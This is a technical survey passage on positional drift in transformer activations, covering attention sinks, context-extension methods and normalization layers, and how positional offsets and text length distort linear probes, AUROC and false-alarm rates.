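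The loss of the attention sink is probably part of the reason the mean changes. When a head's weight on the first token falls from 47% to 0.5%, its average output moves by almost half the distance between the first token's vector and the average of the others.

This could also increase the variance. The share of attention on tokens that differ between texts would rise from 53% to 99.5%. If that attention otherwise kept the same pattern, the standard deviation of the head's output would grow by 87%. But spreading attention over more tokens reduces the variance, and Li and colleagues found that this reduction continues far past the trained length in their toy models. The variance in a full-sized model could therefore rise or fall.

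It is also unclear whether a shift in the positional mean causes the sink to collapse or results from it. Dong and colleagues found that removing the positional means from queries and keys weakens the sink, so a shifted mean could be the cause. But in a RoPE model, unfamiliar rotations could weaken the sink directly, and the positional mean would then change as a result.

### Context extension stretches the positional means

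Developers often extend a model's context length after training. For RoPE models, methods such as Dynamic NTK slow the rotations so that longer texts produce angles similar to those in training. For NoPE models, attention scaling multiplies the attention scores by a constant slightly above 1, which counteracts the spread of attention over more tokens.

Both methods stretch the original series of positional means over the longer text. To measure the stretch, Dong and colleagues matched each new mean to the most similar original one. They then found the last position that matched original position 2,048 and divided it by 2,048. The cosine in the table is the average similarity between the new means and their matches.

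| Method | Target length | Stretch | Cosine | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic NTK (RoPE) | 4,096 | 2.05 | 0.99 | 6.00 |
| Dynamic NTK (RoPE) | 8,192 | 3.75 | 0.96 | 6.78 |
| Attention scaling (NoPE) | 4,096 | 2.56 | 0.98 | 8.95 |
| Attention scaling (NoPE) | 8,192 | 4.30 | 0.94 | 17.87 |

With Dynamic NTK at twice the trained length, all positions up to 4,096 have means within the original range. At four times the length, original position 2,048 corresponds to position 7,680, so the means at the last 512 positions go slightly past that range. The match is also less exact, and perplexity is higher.

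Scaling only the attention to the initial tokens had a similar effect in the NoPE model. At 4,096 tokens, it stretched the means by a factor of 2.38 and gave a perplexity of 9.82. This supports the idea that later positions get much of their positional mean from the initial tokens.

The stretching also affects positions within the original range. After a twofold extension, position 1,000 has roughly the mean that position 500 had before. Positional offsets measured before an extension therefore don't apply at the same positions afterward.

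A model's perplexity can stay stable on a long text even when the model can't use all of it. Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN, another method that slows RoPE's rotations, at twice the trained length without further training. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model did only about as well as one whose input was cut to the trained length. It could not retrieve information from further back.

### Replacing the positional mean

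The similarity between means and perplexity is only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, Dong and colleagues changed the positional mean directly, using a method they call *positional vector replacement*. It needs no further training and works as follows for their NoPE model:

1. Measure the positional means after the fourth layer on many long texts.
2. Take the means for positions 5 to 2,048 and stretch them over a longer range by linear interpolation. With a stretch of 2, for example, position 1,005 receives the original mean from position 505.
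3. Multiply the stretched means by a constant $\alpha$.
4. When the model processes a new text, subtract the measured mean $\mu_t$ from each activation after the fourth layer and add the stretched mean $\hat\mu_t$. Leave the first four tokens unchanged.

The new activation at position $t$ is therefore

$$\hat x_t = x_t - \mu_t + \alpha\,\hat\mu_t .$$

The researchers edited only one layer because positional information spreads to the layers above it. They tried every layer, and editing the fourth gave the lowest perplexity. The stretch shrinks in higher layers, so they used a stretch of 5 to reach four times the trained length. The table shows perplexities on PG-19, a collection of books.

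| Model and method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE, unchanged | 11.92 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| NoPE, replacement with stretch 2 | 13.54 | 15.58 | – | – |
| NoPE, replacement with stretch 5 | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |
| NoPE, attention scaling by 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | 54.26 | >1,000 |
| NoPE, attention scaling by 1.3 | 32.07 | 43.84 | 51.50 | 46.59 |
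| RoPE, Dynamic NTK | 10.17 | 10.45 | 11.28 | 28.58 |

Replacement adds the same vector to every text at a given position, so the vector contains no information about the particular text. Yet replacement reduces perplexity at 4,096 tokens from more than 1,000 to 15.58, which is good evidence that the unfamiliar positional mean causes much of the failure in this model.

The repair is far from complete at 8,192 tokens, and the larger stretch more than doubles perplexity even within the trained length. The original means may not be the ideal target. The best results for this model used an $\alpha$ of 1.1 or 1.3. For the NoPE model trained from scratch, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 reduced perplexity from 110.7 to 29.5 at 4,096 tokens and from 1,078.5 to 44.2 at 8,192.

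A further test would give every late position the same mean, taken from a position within the trained length, such as position 1,000. If that worked equally well, the means would only need to stay within their usual range. If it did worse, their order would matter too.

Dong and colleagues tested replacement only on their own small NoPE models. In a RoPE model, positions past the trained length also produce unfamiliar rotations, which replacement leaves unchanged. For models such as Llama-3-8B, the link between a shifted positional mean and failure past the trained length is therefore still a correlation.

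Some NoPE models do better than these results suggest. Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE from a half-billion-parameter model late in training. At twice its trained length, the resulting model succeeded on 23% to 42% of trials in three retrieval tasks, while the unmodified RoPE model succeeded on none. Dong and colleagues made their NoPE variant in much the same way, yet it failed at twice its trained length. Comparing the positional means of the two NoPE models would be a good test of Dong and colleagues' explanation.

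### Causal evidence from larger RoPE models

The causal evidence for larger RoPE models covers only positions within the trained length. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged activations over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000. In most layers, they found single coordinates whose average rose or fell steadily with position. Because the strings were random, changes in topic cannot explain these trends.

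Editing these coordinates changed the models' behavior, which suggests that their smooth trends are not just chance patterns among thousands of coordinates. In Mistral-7B, subtracting a fixed value from coordinate 213 for one item in a list greatly increased the model's attention to that item.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues prevented an item's tokens from attending to earlier text in layers 2 to 8, which should make the tokens' activations resemble those at the start of a text. Attention to the item then rose in layers 15 to 20, and the model retrieved it more accurately. Giving the item the RoPE positions of the first item did not have the same effect. The positional part of the residual stream therefore affects attention separately from RoPE.

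Reducing or reversing one such coordinate can also improve retrieval, but not reliably. When Yu and colleagues did this for the attention from the last token, average accuracy on a lookup task rose from 82.3% to 97.5% in a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% in Llama-2-13B.

### Activations before and after long-context training

Current models usually get their long context from additional training, so the failures at twice the trained length start at much later positions for them. In *LongReD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects activations on shorter texts. They slowed RoPE's rotations in Llama-3-8B, trained the model on a billion tokens of longer texts, and compared its activations with the original model's on 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens.

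For an extension to 128,000 tokens, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 after the change in rotations and 0.94 after training. For 32,000 tokens, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and in a separate model extended to 262,000 tokens, it rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Training therefore restored much of the original geometry, but not all. If two vectors have the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.94, the difference between them has 35% of that norm. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how much of this difference comes from a change in the positional mean, and it ignores changes in norm. Across a wider set of extended models, those with more similar activations generally kept more of their performance on MMLU, a test that mainly uses short texts.

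Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, compared a model before and after extending its context length from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens. They trained a RoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters to match the output probabilities of the larger Llama 4 Scout. They trained it first on short sequences, then on long ones made of many short documents, with a mask that prevented attention between documents.

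To hold content fixed, researchers repeated the same block of 2,048 tokens 64 times. At the last token before the end marker in each copy, they measured the Euclidean distance between the query vectors of the two versions of the model. The distance didn't clearly grow with position. The query vectors changed most in certain coordinates, especially those that RoPE rotates slowly and that help the model distinguish distant positions.

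The lack of growth is surprising because the first version had been trained only on sequences of 2,048 tokens, while the last copy ended near position 131,000. The attention mask could explain it if it prevented the copies from attending to each other, since no token would then have attended more than 2,048 tokens back. RoPE affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so the model would have processed every copy like a text within the trained length, and no growth would be expected.

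If the copies could attend to each other, the result would be more informative, but later copies would differ partly because the model had already processed the same block. Either way, a single repeated text isn't enough to estimate the mean or variance across texts at each position. Euclidean distance also combines changes in norm and direction.

Models can retain information about order after their context length is extended. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) studied models with 665 million parameters before and after an extension from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict an item's place in a list of 20. Accuracy in the RoPE model was 94.8% before the extension and 94.9% after. In a model with RoPE in its local layers and no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text, accuracy was 82.7% before and 83.9%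 after. They trained separate probes for each version, so a probe from before the extension might still fail afterward if the relevant directions changed.

### The norm and variance in current models

There is much less evidence on the norm and variance past the trained length than on the mean. Dong and colleagues' 2024 comparisons use cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's norm. The closest large survey of current models, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), covers the largest single coordinates and not the norm. It used 5,000 texts cut off at 4,096 tokens or fewer, far below the trained context length of most recent models.

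Results from older models may also not carry over to new designs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) discusses gated attention, which lets a head reduce its output when that output isn't useful. Earlier researchers found that gating in a 15-billion-parameter model lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest coordinate from about 1,053 to 94. The first token's norm spike is probably much smaller in such a model, and the positional mean would depend less on the attention sink.

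Kimi K3 uses similar gates in the layers that attend to the whole text, and its advertised context length is one million tokens. According to Rizwan and colleagues, researchers had published these measurements of attention and activation size only for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and not for Kimi K3. Rizwan and colleagues ran their own experiments on models with only about a million parameters, where gating did not reproduce the large reduction in attention to the first token.

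## What normalization layers remove and what they leave

In a pre-norm transformer, the attention and MLP blocks receive a normalized copy of the residual stream, so drift in the norm or the positional mean affects what they compute only if it remains after normalization. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both remove drift in the norm but leave most positional offsets. Because they also fix the overall scale of the activation, a growing offset can shrink the rest of the normalized activation.

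### The formulas and what they do to drift

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ coordinates, and let $m$ be the average of those coordinates. In notation close to that of Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, the two layers compute

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - m\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-m)^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\varepsilon}} .$$

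Here $\odot$ denotes coordinate-wise multiplication, $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, the gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, an alternative that needs less computation because it keeps the rescaling but omits the mean subtraction.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm both remove any rescaling that multiplies every component of an activation vector by the same factor. If the vector at position 10,000 is 20% longer than the one at position 100 but otherwise the same, the numerator and denominator both grow by 20%, and the output is unchanged.

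A positional offset usually remains after normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the average over the coordinates of one vector, whereas the positional mean is an average over texts. Suppose two texts have the activations (0, 0, 3, −3) and (0, 0, −3, 3), and a late position adds the offset (5, −5, 0, 0) to both. The table ignores LayerNorm's gain and shift.

| | Text A | Text B | Average over texts |
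|---|---|---|---|
| Without the offset | (0, 0, 3, −3) | (0, 0, −3, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) | (0, 0, −1.41, 1.41) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| With the offset | (5, −5, 3, −3) | (5, −5, −3, 3) | (5, −5, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.21, −1.21, 0.73, −0.73) | (1.21, −1.21, −0.73, 0.73) | (1.21, −1.21, 0, 0) |

The coordinates of each vector average to zero, so subtracting the mean in LayerNorm changes nothing. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are therefore identical for these vectors, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out.

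LayerNorm removes an offset that adds the same amount to every coordinate, such as (5, 5, 5, 5). Geometrically, it deletes the component of the activation along $\mathbf 1$. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between the activations and $\mathbf 1$. The average was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it was 101 degrees and subtracting the mean removes about 4% of the squared norm. LayerNorm and RMSNorm should therefore treat positional drift almost identically in most models.

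A change in variance has a less obvious effect. After RMSNorm with a gain of one, every vector has a squared norm of $d$, so the identity for the norm becomes

$$\|\mu_t\|^2 + V_t = d$$

at every position, where $\mu_t$ and $V_t$ are now the mean and total variance of the normalized vectors. If one of the two terms falls, the other has to rise. Suppose the positional mean in the residual stream has norm 6 everywhere, while the total variance falls from 64 to 28. The typical norm falls from 10 to 8. Scaling all vectors back to length 10 gives a mean of norm 6 at the early position and about 7.5 at the late one. Normalization has created a drift in the mean that was absent from the stream.

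### A growing offset shrinks everything else

The offset in the table also roughly halved the coordinates that differ between the texts, from 1.41 to 0.73. This happens because the offset adds to the norm by which the layer divides. If the content has norm $c$ and the offset is orthogonal to it with norm $o$, normalization multiplies the content by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+o^2}}$$

relative to its size without the offset. For content of norm 10, this factor is 1 with no offset, 0.89 with an offset of norm 5 and 0.71 with an offset of norm 10. Every component of the content shrinks equally, including components along concept directions that have nothing to do with position. In the stream itself, the same offset leaves the content unchanged.

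The first token is an extreme case. If a token has norm 14 and its token-specific part has norm 1, normalization reduces that part to about 7% of the size it would have alone. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Llama 2 7B, tokens with a norm spike had different vectors before the layer that creates the spike, but cosine similarities close to 1 after it. RMSNorm then removes the spike in the norm but keeps the direction, so these tokens all end up with nearly the same vector, which contains little information about the token.

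Large fixed components can shrink the content of ordinary tokens too. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinates that are very large for almost every token serve to control the size of the other coordinates after RMSNorm. When activations in a 2-billion-parameter model were capped at 100, training diverged. A cap of 1,000 let training finish but raised the final loss by 0.006. Capping also limits the huge values at the first token, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the role of the coordinates that are large everywhere. With gated attention, which reduces the first-token outliers, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

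These coordinates are large throughout the text, so they aren't in themselves evidence of positional drift. But if their size changed gradually along the sequence, the normalized content would change too.

### The learned gain changes angles

Dividing a vector by its norm preserves its direction, but multiplying its coordinates by different gains can change it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but a gain of 2 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Activations from unrelated texts can therefore have a higher cosine similarity after normalization than before if they share a positional offset that lies mainly in coordinates with large gains.

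Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between each activation and its normalized version. In Llama 3 8B, the angle averaged 20 degrees before attention and 25 degrees before the MLP. Llama 3 uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add a learned shift, so the rotation comes entirely from the gain. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, the averages were 49 and 53 degrees.

The gain also makes the output norms only approximately equal, because it scales activations in different directions by different amounts. Most of the variation still disappears. In Llama 3 8B, the input to attention had an average norm of 12.1 before normalization, with a standard deviation of 3.2 and a maximum of 549. Afterward, the average was 29.5, the standard deviation 0.6 and the maximum 46.

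A small gain can nearly remove an offset from a normalization layer's output without undoing the offset's effect on the content. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found a gain as low as 0.004 on the outlying coordinate, while most other gains were close to 1. Suppose a positional offset grows from 0 to 10 along such a coordinate, and the content has norm 10. The offset almost vanishes from the output, but the content is 29% smaller than it would be without the offset. A plot of the positional mean after normalization could therefore be nearly flat at zero even though every concept score has shrunk.

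### Where the normalization sits

If $F$ is the attention or MLP part of a layer, the three main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Update | What happens to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\text{Norm}(x + F(x))$ | The layer normalizes it after each addition |
| Pre-norm | $x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$ | It accumulates additions of any size |
| Peri-norm | $x + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | It accumulates additions of controlled size |

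The original transformer used post-norm, which *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes as still common in BERT-like models. Gemma 2 uses peri-norm, and Gemma 4 has kept it, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant in which the gain on each output starts at $1/\sqrt{L}$ for a model with $L$ layers, so deeper models start with smaller additions.

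*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared all three arrangements in models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. As training progressed, the variance of the hidden states grew exponentially with depth under pre-norm, roughly linearly under peri-norm and hardly at all under post-norm. These results describe how variance changes across layers rather than across token positions.

Peri-norm also makes the first-token spike smaller. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found that adding a normalization layer to the output of each pre-norm sublayer lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The share of attention sinks hardly changed, falling from 46.0% to 44.7%. The positional mean can therefore still depend on attention to the first token even when the norm curve looks much flatter.

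In pre-norm and peri-norm models, a readout can use either the residual stream or its normalized copy. The stream contains any drift in the norm, and a positional offset adds to the content without shrinking it. The normalized copy has almost no drift in the norm, but the offset remains and the content may shrink. In a post-norm model, the stream between layers is already normalized, so it has the same properties as the normalized copy.

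The two places also call for different concept directions. For a direction $w$ applied after RMSNorm,

$$w \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt d\, \frac{(\gamma \odot w)\cdot x}{\|x\|} ,$$

if we ignore $\varepsilon$. This is the cosine between the raw activation and $\gamma \odot w$, multiplied by a constant. A linear probe on the normalized copy is therefore equivalent to a cosine readout on the stream with a different direction. It inherits the strengths and weaknesses of a cosine readout, even though its formula looks like that of an ordinary linear probe.

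### Post-norm and attention on long inputs

Normalizing after attention can also counteract the shrinkage from averaging over many tokens. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps models handle inputs longer than those they trained on.

Their main task gives the model a list of different tokens and asks which vocabulary tokens are missing. The correct answer is a uniform distribution over the missing tokens. They prove a result for a one-layer model that attends equally to all tokens and has no position encoding or normalization. Suppose the model scores missing tokens above present ones by more than $C$ on lists of one and two tokens. Under a further condition on how much each token changes the scores, it also scores missing tokens higher on lists of $s$ tokens, but the guaranteed gap is only $2C/s$. With eight tokens, the guaranteed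 gap is $C/4$, so the ranking is still correct but the probabilities are less decisive.

Rescaling can close part of the gap because the direction of the attention output still depends on which tokens are present. Suppose each of the $s$ tokens contributes a vector of norm 1 at right angles to the others. Their average has norm $1/\sqrt s$, and each token's part has size $1/s$. Scaling the average back to norm 1 raises each part to $1/\sqrt s$. For 100 tokens, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, but still well below the value of 1 when there is only one token.

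Zsámboki and colleagues compared pre-norm, post-norm and two versions of peri-norm, one of which also normalizes the embeddings. They used 1,000 small models for the main task with a vocabulary of nine tokens, and 100 models for each of the others.

| Task | Length of training inputs | Results on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing tokens | 1 to 8 tokens, depending on the model | Post-norm and peri-norm generalized from length 3, peri-norm also from length 2 |
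| Retrieve the item with the highest priority | 5 to 16 items | Post-norm and peri-norm were more reliably accurate, with a larger advantage at greater lengths |
| Continue nested brackets of 8 types, up to 10 deep | Up to 700 tokens | Post-norm and peri-norm did better than pre-norm |
| Follow a rule about runs of ones and zeros (Tomita 3) | Up to 100 tokens | Peri-norm did better up to length 460 |
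| Produce at most four alternating runs of zeros and ones (Tomita 7) | Up to 100 tokens | All arrangements did about equally well |

With peri-norm, some models generalized from lists of a single token, which goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. Peri-norm didn't help on the last task, however, and the models had at most two transformer layers. The researchers compared each model's best checkpoint, so the scores are somewhat optimistic for every arrangement. The retrieval result agrees with the smaller gains that Li and colleagues found when they applied LayerNorm to attention outputs.

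The same rescaling can strengthen a positional mean. As a head averages over more tokens, the mean makes up more of its output. In the earlier example, the mean's share of the average squared norm rose from 10% at position 1 to 90% at position 81. Without output normalization, the mean that the head adds to the stream is the same size at both positions. If a normalization layer gives every output the same length, the mean's contribution roughly triples, from about 32% to 95% of that length. Output normalization could therefore turn shrinking variance into a growing positional offset in models such as Gemma, although heads that focus on a few tokens would weaken this effect.

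### Models without per-token rescaling

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested whether all four sizes of GPT-2 need to rescale each token separately. The method replaces the standard deviation in the LayerNorm formula with its average over many tokens, so every token is divided by the same number. If the models needed separate rescaling, this change should do lasting damage. The gain, the shift and the subtraction of the coordinate average remain, but these are linear, so they can be merged into the neighboring layers.

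Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models. The researchers therefore replaced one at a time and trained the model further after each change, for a total of 300 to 800 steps. Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed all the normalization layers together during training. The table gives the loss on web text. In the last column, the final LayerNorm, just before the output, is still active.

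| Model | LayerNorm kept, further training | All LayerNorm replaced | All but the final LayerNorm replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 |

A loss increase of 0.067 in GPT-2 Small raises perplexity by about 7%, and one of 0.025 in GPT-2 XL raises it by less than 3%. Longer training did not close the gap. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller increase, 0.0087, after replacing all 25 normalization layers in a model that is similar in size to GPT-2 Small but uses a different attention function. That result comes from a single run.

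A language model of this kind can work almost as well without per-token rescaling. The original models may have relied on it more, because further training changed the activations in a way that made it less necessary. That training included a penalty on differences in scale between positions, because large differences made training unstable. The first token's norm spike disappeared, even in runs without the penalty. When all tokens have similar norms, dividing by each token's own norm is almost the same as dividing by a fixed average.

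Results for training from scratch are mixed. Qiu and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, which raised the final loss by 0.259. Sun and colleagues tried the same kind of function in a larger model and matched RMSNorm's quality, with a perplexity of 10.0 compared with 10.1. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues had to cut theirs to about an eighth of the baseline's to keep training stable, while Sun and colleagues' baseline already used a much lower one.

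The final normalization layer has the separate role of preventing the length of the last activation from affecting the output probabilities. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without this layer, training can lower the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly just by making the activation longer, which makes the model more confident. GPT-2 Medium did become overconfident without LayerNorm, and the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

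In such a model, drift in the norm would affect the predictions. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the model assigns it 7.4 times the probability. If the last activation has the same content at a later position but is 20% longer, the difference grows to 2.4 and the ratio to 11.

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and Kanavalau and colleagues trained their other models on sequences of 512. It is also unclear how well a fixed scale handles unusual inputs. On one broad collection of texts, a very small number of sequences raised the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm to 130, while the median loss stayed close to the original model's. A fixed scale that works for most short texts could therefore fail at position 50,000 if the norm there lies outside the range that occurred in training.

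## How a positional shift biases a linear probe

Normalization leaves most of a positional offset in place, so the offset can affect a linear probe on either the residual stream or its normalized copy. If the offset shifts every score at a late position by the same amount, a fixed threshold will be wrong there, but the ranking of texts at that position won't change. If the concept signal also weakens, the ranking becomes less reliable.

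### From an offset to an error rate

Let $h$ be the activation that a text would have at a typical position in the probe's training data. Let $o_t$ be the difference between the positional mean at position $t$ and the mean at the training positions. If nothing else changes, the score at position $t$ is

$$w\cdot(h+o_t)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot o_t .$$

The offset adds the same amount, $w\cdot o_t$, to the probe's score for every text at that position. The fitted constant $b$ compensates for an offset that was already present in training. But if all the training texts had about the same length, they don't show how activations change with position, so the fitted $w$ may partly point in the direction of those changes.

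The gain can be small even if the offset is large. Suppose $w$ has norm 1, the offset has norm 10 and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. The gain is typically about 0.16 if the directions of $w$ and the offset are unrelated, and 1.5 if their cosine is 0.15.

The probe in the first section had dot products that averaged 0 without the concept and 4 with it. With $b=-2$, the average scores are −2 and +2, and the threshold is 0. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if the activations change at a late position. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 50% is chance.

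| Change at the late position | False positives | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| Offset of +1.5 along the probe | 31% | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| All activations half as long | 0.003% | 50% | 99.8% |
| Average scores at −1 and +1 (half the signal) | 16% | 16% | 92% |
| Noise twice as large | 16% | 16% | 92% |

If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two average scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation within each group, then

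$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An offset changes neither $\Delta$ nor $\sigma$. Halving the length of the activations halves both, so the ratio stays the same. Only a change in the signal relative to the noise affects AUROC.

A change of scale causes errors because $b$ doesn't change with the activations. If all activations are $c$ times as long, the score is positive when

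$$w\cdot h > -\frac{b}{c} .$$

With $b=-2$ and $c=0.5$, a text needs an original dot product of 4 instead of 2 to pass the threshold, and half of the texts with the concept score too low. If $b$ is zero, scaling by $c$ never changes the sign of the score. Scaling every activation to unit length before fitting also prevents these errors, with little loss of accuracy in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests. However, it doesn't remove an offset.

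Raising the threshold to 1.5 at the late position would fully correct the offset in the second row. In the last two rows, the scores of the two groups overlap too much for any threshold to bring the average of the two error rates below 16%.

The offset matters even more if the concept is rare. If one text in 1,000 contains the concept, the original probe raises about 23 false alarms for every true detection, and the offset increases that to about 308.

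### Pooling positions can hide errors or create them

Overall figures can hide the problem if most test texts are short. Suppose 5% of texts are long and only those have the +1.5 offset. The overall false positive rate rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, although it is 31% for the long texts. AUROC is even less sensitive, and the pooled AUROC is still 98.9% if half of the texts are long.

Pooling can also make a good probe look useless. Suppose the offset for long texts is +4, all the texts with the concept are short, and all the others are long. Both groups then have an average score of +2, so the pooled AUROC is 50%, even though the AUROC for texts of the same length would be 99.8%.

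With the opposite arrangement, a useless probe can look good. If its score contains no information about the concept but rises by 1.5 in long texts, and all the texts with the concept are long, its AUROC is 86%. Calculating the error rates and AUROC separately for each range of positions would reveal all three problems.

### When a probe learns position

The probe may also learn to use position if its training labels correlate with length. Suppose one coordinate of the activation averages −1 without a concept and +1 with it. A second coordinate averages −1 in short texts and +1 in long ones. Both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the texts with the concept are all long and the others are all short, the two coordinates predict the concept equally well, and the best linear probe adds them. Its error on texts like those in training is 7.9%, compared with 15.9% for the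 first coordinate alone.

On a long text without the concept, however, the two coordinates cancel on average, so half of these texts become false positives. For the same reason, the probe misses half of the short texts with the concept. A test set with the same correlation as the training set would not reveal either failure.

Labels often correlate with length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 65.7%, compared with 88.1% for the activations. After the researchers removed whatever a linear function of length could predict, the activations still gave 84.2%, so length explains little of the probe's success.

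Small differences in text length can be enough to bias a probe. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared plausible and specious claims about research methods. The texts were roughly 400 tokens long, and the specious ones were shorter by an average of 5, 26 and 41 tokens in three subject areas. A classifier that used only length reached an AUROC of 81%. After the researchers removed the direction that best predicted length, a probe trained in one area and tested in another still averaged 79%. The activations therefore contained more than length, which the original accuracy alone could not have shown.

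The same problem can arise within a single text. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to recognize the type of each step in a model's written reasoning. A classifier given only the step's position in the text, divided into 50 intervals, could also predict the type to some extent, particularly for steps that extract information or give the final answer. The probes on activations did better for every type of step in all three models.

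In an extreme case, response length can make AUROC almost meaningless. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. These responses always run to the 4,096-token limit, so a rule that checks only whether a response reached the limit has an almost perfect AUROC. However, the rule can never warn in time because it flags a response only at the last token.

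De Negri and colleagues also trained linear probes at different layers of Apertus 8B, an open model. AUROC for whole responses stayed above 96% at every layer. But the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens just before the repetition as the probe at the worst layer. AUROC didn't reflect this difference because each response's score was that of its highest-scoring token, which usually came deep inside the repetition.

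### Accumulation over many tokens

Taking the highest score in a text creates another effect of length, even if scores don't change with position. If each token independently has a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n .$$

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability that at least one does is 9.5% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. The chance per token is the same at every position, but a longer text has more tokens that could exceed the threshold. To keep the probability at 5% for 1,000 tokens, the chance per token would have to be about 0.005%.

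Drift in a probe's scores changes its false-positive rate per token. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the threshold gives a rate of 0.1%. An upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to 0.48%, and the probability of a false alarm in 100 tokens from 9.5% to 38%. A plot of the share of harmless tokens above the threshold at each position is flat if false alarms only accumulate with length, and rises or falls if the scores drift.

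Accumulation can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a probe produces nothing but independent noise, and each text's score is its highest token score. In a pair of texts with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens, every token is equally likely to have the highest score, so the first text wins with probability

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2} .$$

If all the texts with the concept have 4,096 tokens and all the others have 500, this useless probe has an AUROC of 89%. Part of the high AUROC for repetitive responses could therefore come from their length, even if the activations contained no positional information.

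False alarms accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts, because the scores of neighboring tokens are not independent. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) used a probe to decide at which tokens to edit a model's activations so that it would not recite its training data. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, about 10% of tokens scored above the probe's threshold. If the scores were independent, a token and the one before it would both exceed the threshold at about 1% of positions, but they did so at 1.5% to 2.9%, depending on the kind of document and the strength of the edit. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, so a text has fewer independent chances for one than it has tokens.

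Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a fixed threshold carried over to other texts. They set the threshold so that 10% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, would exceed it.

| Text | Share of tokens above the threshold |
|---|---|
| New texts from the Pile | 10.1% |
| Contexts of 600 tokens | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| Chat instructions | 12.7% |
| School math problems | 5.7% |
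| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

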